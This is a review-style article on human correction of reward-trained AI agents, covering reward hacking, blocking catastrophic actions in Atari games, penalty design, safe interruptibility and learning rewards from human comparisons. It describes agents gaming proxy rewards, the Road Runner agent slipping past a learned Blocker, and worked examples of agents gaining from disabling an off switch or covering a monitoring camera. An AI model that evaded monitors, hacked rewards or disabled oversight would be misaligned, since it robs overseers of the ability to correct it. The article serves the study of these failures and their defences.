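# Human correction of AI systems trained by reward: feedback, intervention and penalties in healthcare and finance

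## How reward training goes wrong and how a person can correct it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something, a formula scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely next time. Engineers have used it for programs that play board games, steer robots, recommend films and, in systems such as ChatGPT, answer questions. It suits problems in which each choice affects later options and nobody can write out the right move for every situation. Problems usually come from the formula, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, and the people who wrote the formula may discover only afterwards that they scored the wrong thing. Someone then has to correct the program, and the methods for doing so differ considerably in the resources they require and the problems they fix.

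### States, actions and rewards

The program that chooses actions is the *agent*. At each step its surroundings are in some *state*, and it picks an *action*. For a program that suggests drug doses in intensive care, the state could be the patient's blood pressure and latest laboratory results, and the actions would be the doses on offer. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward function* is the formula that scores each step. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, with later rewards usually counting for less:

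G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at once, 9 if it comes after one step, and about 1.2 if it comes after twenty steps.

Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, argues that people are part of reinforcement learning from the start, because they pick the problem, define the states and actions, write the reward function and judge whether the result is fit to use. "Human-in-the-loop" usually refers to arrangements in which a person's judgement enters training or is required before an action takes effect. Since the agent does none of the earlier work itself, people are always involved, and the term describes the degree of their involvement.

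### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The reward formula that designers write down is called a *proxy reward* because it doesn't exactly match what they want. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on that formula in a way that defeats its purpose.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known case of reward training going wrong. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. They assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent did learn to score highly, but it did so by circling in a lagoon and knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players.

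*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this formally. A proxy is hackable if it ranks one policy above another while the true reward ranks them the other way round. Suppose a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two. If the proxy rewards the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal is possible, so leaving out the kitchen is harmless in this example.

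Such luck is rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every policy is allowed, including those that choose partly at random, two reward functions can be free of hacking only if one of them rewards everything equally. This standard is strict, because a single pair of policies that the two functions rank in opposite order is enough to fail it, and training may never come near that pair. But they also cite experiments in which other researchers wrote proxy rewards for nine settings and observed hacking in five. The problem persists in larger systems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats exploitation of a flawed proxy as an inevitable result of reducing a complex aim to a simple score and then optimising hard against a fixed evaluator.

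### Where a person can act

An *overseer*, meaning anyone who watches, judges or can stop the agent, has five main levers.

| Correction | Effect on what the agent does now | Effect on what it learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite the reward function | None until training resumes | Changes the target |
| Compare or score behaviours | None at first | Changes the target, by way of people's judgements |
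| Block or replace an action | Immediate | Depends on the learning algorithm |
| Add a penalty | None on the action already taken | Makes the behaviour less likely, if training continues |
| Halt the system | Immediate | None if training stops too; repeated halts during training can distort it |

A designer who rewrites a faulty reward can easily get it wrong again. Suppose the circling boat earns 1 point per step forever, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, so its return is 10. The designer adds a bonus of 50 for finishing, which takes twenty steps and earns nothing on the way. Discounted to the start, that bonus is worth only about 6, so the boat keeps circling. The bonus would have to exceed 82 to make finishing the better choice. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, attributes the fault to "shaping", which means rewarding intermediate steps to make learning easier. Shaping is safe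 if it is "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent gains reward for making progress and loses it for undoing that progress, so it gains nothing from the shaping by going in a circle.

A person can also judge behaviour directly instead of changing the formula. One way is to ask people which of two behaviours is better and fit a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts their answers. Another is to have people score the agent as it acts, but they do not score the way the algorithms assume. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people train a simulated kitchen robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative messages. About 70% of the messages were positive, and most were already positive in the first quarter of training, before the robot was doing anything right. Fifteen of the people rewarded an empty bowl or tray on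 the shelf to hint that the robot should pick it up next, but the algorithm could only treat the hint as praise for the current state of the kitchen.

People can also praise or blame the same action depending on what came before it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants trained a virtual dog, marking each step from −50 to 50. All of them eventually saw the dog begin the same mediocre route. That first step got an average mark of 9.8 from those who had watched the dog behave badly until then, and −18.3 from those who had watched it take the mediocre route all along. Participants were marking improvement over the dog's earlier behaviour. A program that adds up such marks as if they were reward can fall into loops that collect praise without achieving anything, the same failure as the boat's,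 with a person's praise in place of the targets. The paper's remedy is an algorithm that treats each mark as a judgement of how much better or worse the action was than the agent's usual behaviour.

Blocking and halting, together called *intervention*, differ from other corrections because they work before anyone has repaired the reward. They can also have unintended effects on learning. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. An outdoor job is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, though nobody wanted to discourage outdoor work.

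Whether this happens depends on how the algorithm updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action in each state, and updates those estimates as if the best-rated action will come next, whatever actually comes next. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action that really followed, so an overseer who forces a poor action changes Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is unaffected in the long run, provided that the interruption forces an action on the agent and that the agent still gets to try everything often enough. To guarantee the second condition, they let interruptions fail some of the time during training and gradually phased the failures out, which is a problem where one failure could kill somebody.

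Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the result to any rule for changing an agent's actions. Q-learning settles on the policy that would be best if no one interfered. Methods that keep whatever policy collects the most reward settle on the one that is best with the overseer present, which can include disabling the off switch or avoiding places where the overseer can act. Q-learning's indifference to the overseer is safer, but an agent that learns nothing from being blocked has no reason to stop attempting the blocked action, so the overseer can never leave.

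Developers who want a system to learn from interventions must therefore design its training to make that happen. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a paper on robot learning, describes methods that penalise the behaviour leading up to an intervention, or that rate the human's action above the one it replaced. It also notes that when a person rescues a failing attempt and the attempt then succeeds, the success can raise the estimated value of the mistakes that made the rescue necessary.

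### Approving every action, or watching

A human overseer can either approve each action before it takes effect or watch the agent act freely and step in. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that checks how EU institutions handle personal data, covers both arrangements in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), where oversight means monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary.

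If the person is absent or slow, an action that needs approval waits, while one that is only being watched goes ahead. Approval takes labour in proportion to the number of actions, and it encourages people to approve them without proper checks. Watching takes less labour, but the person must be paying attention at the right moment. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over control when it meets a case it cannot handle; many systems have no mechanism for doing so.

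A person watching the system also has to react quickly. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay in human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot in their study made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it made between 6 and 24 more decisions before a trainer's response arrived. When the response was a score, they could correct for the delay by crediting the score to an earlier step, but this doesn't work for blocking an action, which a person has to do before the action happens.

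### How large should a penalty be?

A penalty is a negative amount added to the reward when an overseer marks behaviour as unwanted. Designing one takes more thought than just making it large, as a small example shows.

Say an agent can take an honest action that earns 6, take a shortcut that earns 10, or do nothing and earn 0. An overseer charges a penalty p for shortcuts but makes mistakes, catching a shortcut with probability q and wrongly penalising the honest action with probability f. On average the shortcut is then worth 10 − qp and the honest action 6 − fp. The honest action beats the shortcut only if

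(q − f)p > 4,

and it beats doing nothing only if

fp < 6.

With q = 0.8 and f = 0.3, the first condition gives p > 8 and the second p < 20.

| Penalty p | Shortcut | Honest action | Nothing | Best for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 6 | 4.5 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Honest action |
| 25 | −10 | −1.5 | 0 | Nothing |

An agent will keep misbehaving if the penalty is too small to outweigh the reward it gains. But some penalties are applied to honest work by mistake, so if the penalty is too large, honest work also loses reward on average and the agent learns to do nothing.

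The range of useful penalties depends on how well the overseer can tell the shortcut from honest work. If f falls to 0.1, any penalty between about 6 and 60 works. If f rises to 0.4, the range shrinks to 10–15, and at f = 0.5 no penalty works. A workable p exists only if f/q is below 6/10, the ratio of the honest reward to the shortcut's. Otherwise, raising the penalty doesn't help. The larger the shortcut's reward relative to the honest one, the better the overseer has to be at telling the two apart.

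In research on language models, q − f is called Youden's index. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, trained a model to write code while deliberately corrupting the pass-or-fail marks it received. The model improved when the index was positive and got steadily worse when it was negative. The threshold was zero because wrong answers had no built-in advantage, whereas the shortcut in the example above starts 4 points ahead.

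All this assumes that the overseer's mistakes are random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the rate. Random errors mostly slowed learning, though one model collapsed with 30% of its marks flipped, even though the index was still 0.4. Errors that a model could learn to trigger were far worse. In one experiment, a checker wrongly accepted answers because they contained the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In the example's terms, the agent had found a shortcut for which q is zero. Raising p then does harm because it affects everything the agent does except the shortcut.

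Designers can avoid guessing p in advance. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips earn enough, reckless driving remains worthwhile despite a fixed fine. Designers can instead set an acceptable collision rate and let the training procedure raise the fine until the car meets it. The hard choice is then where to set the limit. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight simulated robot tasks and found that the best penalty weight varied greatly from task to task. Nobody could have predicted from the tasks how much a stricter limit would reduce the average return. Cutting the permitted safety cost from 25 to 10 lowered the return from 23.8 to 5.8 in one task, but only from 45.2 to 43.4 in another.

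### Why healthcare and finance are hard settings

Designers can find a workable penalty for a game-playing agent by running it thousands of times and watching it fail. A hospital cannot let a program try doses on patients to see which ones do harm, and a firm that lets a program experiment in a live market loses money on its mistakes, as may everyone trading with it. Developers therefore rely on simulators and old records, which may not show what an untried action would have done. The people whose judgement sets q and f must be able to tell a sound dose or trade from a merely plausible one, and such people are scarce and have other work.

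## Blocking dangerous actions in Atari games, and what it costs in human hours

The most direct way to keep a learning program from doing harm is to have a person watch it and block every dangerous action. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made the first careful measurement of how much labour this takes. They used three Atari games, where failure hurts nobody, to test whether an agent could learn to play well without causing a single catastrophe. They defined a catastrophe as an action the overseer would not accept under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For instance, a self-driving car may go too slowly while it learns, but it may never hit a pedestrian.

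An agent that learns purely by trial and error can't meet that standard, because it finds out that an action is terrible only by taking it or a very similar one.

### A person between the agent and the game

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had already described a general way to do this. It puts a program between the agent and its surroundings that lets a person change the states the agent sees, the actions it sends and the rewards it receives. The agent itself needs no changes, so the method works with many different learning algorithms. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and stepping into a lava pit gives a reward of −200. When the agent tries to step into a pit, the person blocks the move, reports that the agent is still on the same square and sends a reward of −200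 or lower. The agent can't tell whether the person or the grid produced that result, but it becomes less likely to try the move again.

An overseer who blocks too freely may rule out the best move. Abel and colleagues worked out a rule that avoids this. If the overseer's estimate of each action's long-run value is never wrong by more than β, the overseer should block an action only when its estimated value is more than 2β below the highest estimate. The best action always gets through, because at worst the overseer rates it β too low and some other action β too high. Some poor actions also get through, but none whose true value is more than 4β below the best. For example, if β is 1 and the best action is worth 10, the overseer always blocks anything worth less than 6. Real overseers rarely know their own β, though. Abel and colleagues also tested the arrangement with programs instead of people,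 because using a real person would have been too much work.

In the Atari experiment, Saunders and Sastry oversaw the agent themselves. They slowed the game down and spent about four and a half hours checking every frame and the action the agent proposed. They let harmless actions through. When an action was catastrophic, they sent a safe one to the game instead and gave the agent a penalty in place of its normal reward. The computer recorded each screen, each proposed action and whether the overseer had blocked it.

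They then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, on these records to predict which actions the overseer would have blocked. Missing a catastrophe is much worse than stopping a harmless move, so they tuned the Blocker to block whenever there was serious doubt and accepted some needless blocks. The Blocker then replaced the human overseer and screened the agent's actions at full game speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

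| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Without any oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Blocking didn't hold back learning, since the blocked agents scored better than agents that were penalized but not blocked. In Pong, the same Blocker also worked on agents with different designs, and even on one that Saunders and colleagues had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The hours a person spends supervising one agent can therefore help protect others.

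The Road Runner result is a fiftyfold improvement, but it still amounts to one death every 10,000 frames, or about 1,600 over 16 million frames of play. The games were also favourable cases, because Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which someone who sees them coming can prevent with a single action at the last moment. Anyone can see a paddle drifting towards the bottom of the screen in Pong, but an overseer would have to be good at the game to catch the mistake that loses a point, which may happen hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

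### Why a penalty without blocking failed

The comparison agents received a penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing stopped them from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole game, which was more than enough to outweigh any reward from a catastrophe. In Space Invaders the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, which ruled out a penalty of that size. Catastrophes became much rarer in all three games but never stopped entirely.

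Saunders and colleagues suspected that the Pong agent was forgetting the penalty. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of adjustable numbers. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, it no longer collects examples of what happens there, and each update from ordinary play can overwrite some of what it learned about the zone. Eventually the agent enters the zone again, receives the penalty and relearns to avoid it.

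Another possible explanation was that the agent, which chose its actions partly at random, occasionally entered the zone by chance. To tell the two explanations apart, Saunders and colleagues took an agent that had mastered Pong under the Blocker and counted how often it attempted a catastrophe, with and without randomness and with and without further learning.

| Choice of actions | Still learning? | Attempted catastrophes per 1,000 episodes |
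| --- | --- | --- |
| Partly random | Yes | 12 |
| Always the top-rated action | Yes | 79 |
| Partly random | No | 3 |
| Always the top-rated action | No | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone didn't help, but setting the learning rate to zero did. Consistent with this, the agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 30% long after it had mastered the game.

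This limit on penalties applies whatever their size. An agent that keeps learning needs reminders, and under a pure penalty scheme each reminder requires another catastrophe. Freezing the agent solves the problem but also stops it from adapting. The Blocker avoids the problem because its training is over, so it no longer learns or forgets.

Another remedy is to replay earlier human demonstrations during training. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2023), Peng, Mo and colleagues had people teach simulated cars to drive by taking the controls. The cars sometimes failed to pull away at the start of a run, even though the person had shown them how several times, because those few seconds were a tiny part of the data. The researchers therefore drew half of every training batch from the human's driving. In one simulator, the cars reached their destination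 in 73% of runs with this change and 33% without it. Records of past catastrophes could presumably be replayed in the same way, if someone has collected them.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

Road Runner has a flaw much like the one in the boat race. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1. An agent that hasn't yet mastered Level 2 earns more points that way, so it learns to die on purpose.

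An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. The death rate stayed low for most of training, with a few spikes, but after 16 million frames it rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. When Saunders and colleagues watched the videos, they saw the agent run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, the character that chases it. Screens with the agent in that position look different from most others, and the Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger.

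The agent could do this without understanding the Blocker. It tried a huge number of variations, and training reinforced whichever ones earned points. If a classifier fails to catch some actions that earn reward, a long enough search is likely to find them. Testing the Blocker on ordinary play beforehand would have shown little, because ordinary play seldom reached the situations where it failed.

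To fix the Blocker, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train it, then trained it again. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. About 7% more human time therefore removed 95% of the remaining deaths, which suggests that checking existing labels can be worth more than collecting new ones. The researchers knew the Blocker needed fixing only because the game counts deaths automatically. Where nobody counts failures, a similar flaw could go unnoticed indefinitely.

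### What the hours depend on

The time a person spends is the time needed to judge one observation multiplied by the number of observations. Most observations are harmless, and the Blocker needs a certain number of catastrophic ones to learn from. Saunders and colleagues therefore wrote the cost as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time per observation, N is the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs to see, and ρ (rho) is the number of observations that the person must sit through for each of them. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

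0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s ≈ 4.4 hours.

The middle number was that low only because the agent was a beginner that kept blundering into the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames it had learned to stay out, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Had the overseers started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s ≈ 111 days.

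Teaching a classifier that a paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen would take a person 111 days without sleep, or about 333 eight-hour working days. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person needs at least about 0.1 seconds to judge each observation, and at that speed the job would still take two weeks around the clock.

So the better an agent behaves, the more human time it takes to collect each example of bad behaviour. A careful agent may still need a Blocker, since nobody can be sure that its good habits will carry over to new situations. Supervision can itself make examples scarce. In Space Invaders, the overseer's first penalties taught the agent to stay at the left edge of the screen, where it was safe from further penalties. It hardly ever went under the middle and right-hand barriers, so the overseer had almost no chance to block it there. Saunders and colleagues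 estimated that waiting for enough examples would have taken 70 hours. They avoided this wait by starting some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right.

That trick works when someone knows where the dangers are and can place the agent next to them. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, and agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames just to reach all the rooms. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching that many frames would take a person at least a year.

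The formula also shows how to reduce the human hours. A better classifier needs fewer examples, which lowers N. Agents that explore aggressively at first, or that practise causing catastrophes in a simulator, lower ρ. The person could also take breaks while the agent is far from any danger, but a program would then have to decide when to call them back without ever overlooking a new kind of danger, which is as hard as the Blocker's own task. The formula applies only if the person can keep up with the agent. The overseers could slow the game to do so, but nobody can slow down a stock market in the same way.

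### Learning more from each intervention

Robotics researchers have since greatly reduced the human hours needed, mainly by getting more information from each intervention. An agent whose move is blocked in Pong learns only that the move was wrong, but when a person takes over a robot's controls, the recording also shows what the robot should have done at each step until the person lets go.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, used PVP4Real to train a four-legged robot and a four-wheeled delivery robot without a reward function. The robot chose a movement five times a second, and a person with a joystick could override it. PVP4Real gives a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the robot's overridden action, then spreads these values to earlier steps with the same kind of updating as Q-learning. It also directly trains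 the robot to copy the person's actions.

Each task took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and was finished within 15 minutes including the computer's overhead. The delivery robot learned to drive down a corridor using only its camera images. In 20 trials of each kind, it always succeeded at driving straight and at stopping when a person suddenly appeared. It succeeded in 90% of trials with a person walking around it and 85% with fixed obstacles. A robot trained to copy the same amount of human driving succeeded in 25% to 60% of trials. The four-legged robot learned to follow a walking person and succeeded in every trial, even when the person turned sharply, which nobody had done during training.

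The delivery robot's seven minutes and the Atari experiment's four and a half hours aren't directly comparable, because the two experiments had different aims. Saunders and colleagues wanted no catastrophes at all, and most of the human time went on waiting for rare events. The delivery robot failed three of its 20 trials with fixed obstacles. That may be acceptable for a slow robot in a corridor, but it doesn't show that seven minutes is enough to reach the reliability that the Atari overseers wanted.

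Arm movements are harder to teach. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to press a bell, push a ball and move a sandbag. Their method treats every takeover as evidence that the person preferred their own action to the robot's in that situation. It also learns how much weight to give each comparison. The weight is high where the person's action still looks better than what the robot would now do, and falls as the robot improves. For the bell, the weight ended up concentrated just above the button, where a sideways approach knocks the bell over.

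Working without help after training, the arm succeeded in 100% of attempts with the bell, 70% with the ball and 68% with the sandbag. The best of five rival methods reached 100%, 46% and 66%, so the clear gain was on the ball. The arm also needed fewer takeovers as training went on. But the person's corrections weren't enough by themselves. When Mo and colleagues removed the ordinary reward for completing the task, success with the bell dropped to 34%.

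All these methods need someone to watch the whole time. Muraleedharan and J H (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid that with SPARQ, a method in which the robot asks for help only when its progress stalls or reverses. They tested it on a simulated arm picking up a cube. Without help, the arm eventually succeeded 61% of the time. With SPARQ, it succeeded every time and used 13.2% of the feedback budget. Asking at every opportunity also led to success every time but used 26.6% of the budget, while asking at random moments achieved the same result with only 12.6%.

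The experiment shows that half the feedback was unnecessary, but not that SPARQ is good at choosing which half. Muraleedharan and J H say the task was so simple that help was about equally useful at any moment. They expect the method to do better on harder tasks but haven't tested it on them yet. Even if it does, stalled progress is a sign that a robot needs teaching but a poor indicator of danger, because an agent can make good progress while heading towards a hazard.

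### How far these results reach

The robot tasks are short, and the overseer can see at once whether something is going wrong. Peng, Liu and Zhou left longer journeys and handling objects to future work. Mo and colleagues found that learning gets harder as tasks get longer, and that it works best where success is easy to recognise. By contrast, a bad dose of a drug may cause harm hours later, when intervening no longer helps.

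The corrections are also less reliable than the success rates suggest. For *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with operating robots supervised simulated ones through about 2,000 attempts at three tasks, and the researchers could calculate how good each action was. People tended to step in at sensible moments, when the robot had stopped making progress, but their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% (hardly better than chance) to 69.9% of corrections.

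More complicated machines make this worse. Human-shaped robots are so hard to steer by remote control that *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers as a mixture of good and bad examples from the outset. To test how much sloppy corrections matter, Mo and colleagues had the person move the arm only away from danger, not towards the goal. Their method's success rate with the sandbag fell from 68% to 52%, while that of its closest rival, which copies the person's corrections more literally, fell from 66% to 30%.

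Overseeing training also strains people. In the 2023 driving experiments, the person was in control for 37% of the 40,000 steps in one simulator and had to stay alert for the rest. Trainers complained of fatigue when a car moved jerkily and unpredictably, which was part of the reason the researchers removed the randomness from its choices. They stated that their method assumes a human who pays attention throughout training. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call this the "human bottleneck": constant watching tires people, they react late and their time is expensive, so training can't run for long or on many robots at once.

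Some researchers have responded by automating the overseer again. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a learned module that interrupts a robot when its progress has stalled for a while and steers it back towards a situation that went well before. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), the module continues to learn alongside the robot, and a person remains available as a safety backstop. This divides the work as the Blocker did, with better components, and saves human hours in the same way. What the Road Runner agent did in the corner of the screen is a reason to keep the person.

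### When interventions carry a penalty

If human time is the main constraint, an obvious approach is to penalize the agent when a person has to intervene. *RLIF* (2023) uses the overseer's decision to intervene as the only reward signal, so the agent learns to avoid interventions. *Res-HIL* (2026) instead adds a penalty to the ordinary reward. It penalizes the last few steps before each takeover, the final one most heavily, since those steps probably caused the problem. It does this only for the first few takeovers in an episode, because otherwise the penalties could outweigh the reward for completing the task.

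In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), larger penalties made a simulated running robot safe sooner but reduced the reward it earned after training.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent may have several ways to avoid being interrupted. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft under an overseer who pressed an emergency stop whenever it came down too fast near the ground. The agent could avoid the emergency stop by landing gently or by never going near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid interventions, using RLIF's method, learned to stay in the air.

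Pronovost and colleagues explain this by considering which policies lead to the fewest interventions. If the overseer steps in at every departure from the best action, only the best policy qualifies, so avoiding interventions is the same as doing the job. If the overseer steps in only at a few dangerous moments, many policies qualify, including useless ones. The researchers therefore start from a policy that already reflects some knowledge of the task, and penalise the agent both for straying from it and for being stopped. The agent trained this way landed, but all the overseers in these experiments were programs, and human overseers are less consistent.

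An overseer who intervenes only in emergencies saves labour but tells the agent very little about what it should be doing. Rewarding takeovers did not solve this problem in a preliminary test for the 2023 driving study. The researchers gave the agent +1 for every step that a person controlled, intending to reinforce good driving, but the agent learned to drive badly all the time so that the person would keep taking over.

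The most worrying possibility is that an agent learns to prevent intervention. In the earlier example, a shortcut earns 10 and honest work earns 6. Suppose a camera catches every shortcut, so the overseer can block it and impose a penalty, but the agent can cover the camera by giving up 1 in reward. Honest work still earns 6, but covering the camera and then taking the shortcut earns 9. A larger penalty makes no difference, because an agent that has covered the camera is never penalized. Making the camera harder to cover would help, because honest work is the better choice once covering the camera reduces the agent's reward by more than 4.

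### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong gave a theoretical reply to this problem in 2016. Their idea was to keep interruptions out of the task that the agent learns. When an overseer presses the button, the agent's own rule for choosing actions gives way for a while to another rule, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the edge". In each state s, the agent then chooses action a with probability

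θ · I(s) · π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s).

Here π is the agent's own policy, π_INT is the policy it follows during an interruption, I(s) is the probability that an interruption is called for in state s, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions during training, its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Such an agent gains nothing by disabling the interruption button, because it acts as if the button will never be pressed.

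Q-learning has this property. Orseau and Armstrong gave it to Sarsa with a small change, which makes Sarsa update its estimates after an interruption using the action its own policy would have picked. They also proved a version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. This proof addresses the concern that any sufficiently capable agent would resist being switched off.

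Because some interruptions must fail during training, θ can approach 1 only gradually. Orseau and Armstrong proved that it is sufficient to set θ to 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, about one interruption in 14 would still fail after a million steps. A smaller constant makes failures rarer, but the agent takes longer to learn what it would do without interruptions. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a paper on drones, assumes instead that every override works once the drone is in use. It also adds a rule for when the supervisor hands control back, which the original definition lacked.

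Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without estimating the value of each action, could be made safe in the same way. The agents that played Pong and Road Runner used a method that relies partly on such adjustments. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) picks out one of the algorithms that Langlois and Everitt analysed, a version of Sarsa that learns from the modified action and tries to disable its off switch.

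Safe interruptibility also conflicts with penalising interventions. The theory assumes that the reward function is correct and that an interruption adds nothing to it. In the camera example, a Q-learning agent that the overseer blocks but doesn't penalise still values the shortcut at 10, provided it sometimes gets through during training. Covering the camera would reduce that to 9, so the agent leaves the camera alone, though it keeps attempting the shortcut. With a penalty, the agent learns to avoid the shortcut while the camera can see it, and now has a reason to cover the camera. A designer who penalises interventions to save the overseer's hours must therefore make sure that the agent cannot reach the camera or the button.

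## Repairing a faulty reward by comparing behaviours: the insulin-dosing test

An overseer can rarely judge a single insulin dose for a person with type 1 diabetes in time to block it, because the quality of a dosing policy shows only over many doses. But the overseer can later compare the records of two periods of treatment and say which went better for the patient.

In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used comparisons of this kind to correct an agent that doses insulin for a simulated patient. The agent's written reward prioritised saving money on insulin and hospital visits, and training on it produced an agent that kept costs low in ways that harmed the patient's health. The researchers kept the faulty reward and learned a correction to add to it.

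### From comparisons to a reward

Suppose the written reward gives cheap treatment a total of −2 and careful treatment a total of −4, because careful treatment uses more insulin. A doctor looks at both records and prefers the careful one. To learn from that answer, a program needs a rule that connects scores with people's choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

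R(A) is the total reward for behaviour A, and the probability of preferring one behaviour depends only on the difference between the two totals. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other. In the example, the written reward implies that the doctor will prefer cheap treatment with probability 0.88 and careful treatment with probability 0.12.

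The training procedure then adjusts the scores to make the answers people actually gave more probable. It does this by minimising a *loss*, which for each comparison is

loss = −ln P(the answer the person gave).

The doctor's answer had a probability of 0.12, so the loss is 2.13. If careful treatment were 2 points ahead instead of 2 points behind, the loss would be 0.13. The program can produce this lead by lowering the score of cheap treatment by 4, raising the score of careful treatment by 4, or moving each by 2. The loss is the same in all three cases, so the doctor's answer alone doesn't determine which change to make.

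### Learning the whole reward from people's answers

Researchers had for years learned rewards from comparisons in simple tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the method work for agents built from large neural networks, which may need thousands of hours of practice. The agents had no access to the real reward. While an agent practised against the current reward model, people compared pairs of short clips from its practice, and the researchers used the answers to keep retraining the reward model. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer.

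Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare behaviours because people did this more consistently than they gave scores. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability of any answer at 95%, however much the two behaviours' rewards differ, so a slip on an obvious pair can't cause a huge change in the reward.

Agents trained on 700 comparisons per task did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the real reward. Agents for seven Atari games were trained on 5,500 comparisons per game, with mixed results. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. The researchers also taught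 a simulated robot to do backflips, for which no written reward existed, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

The estimated cost of 5,000 answers is about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. Unlike the overseers of the Atari games, the person giving the answers doesn't have to react in time, but nothing stops the agent from doing harm while it practises.

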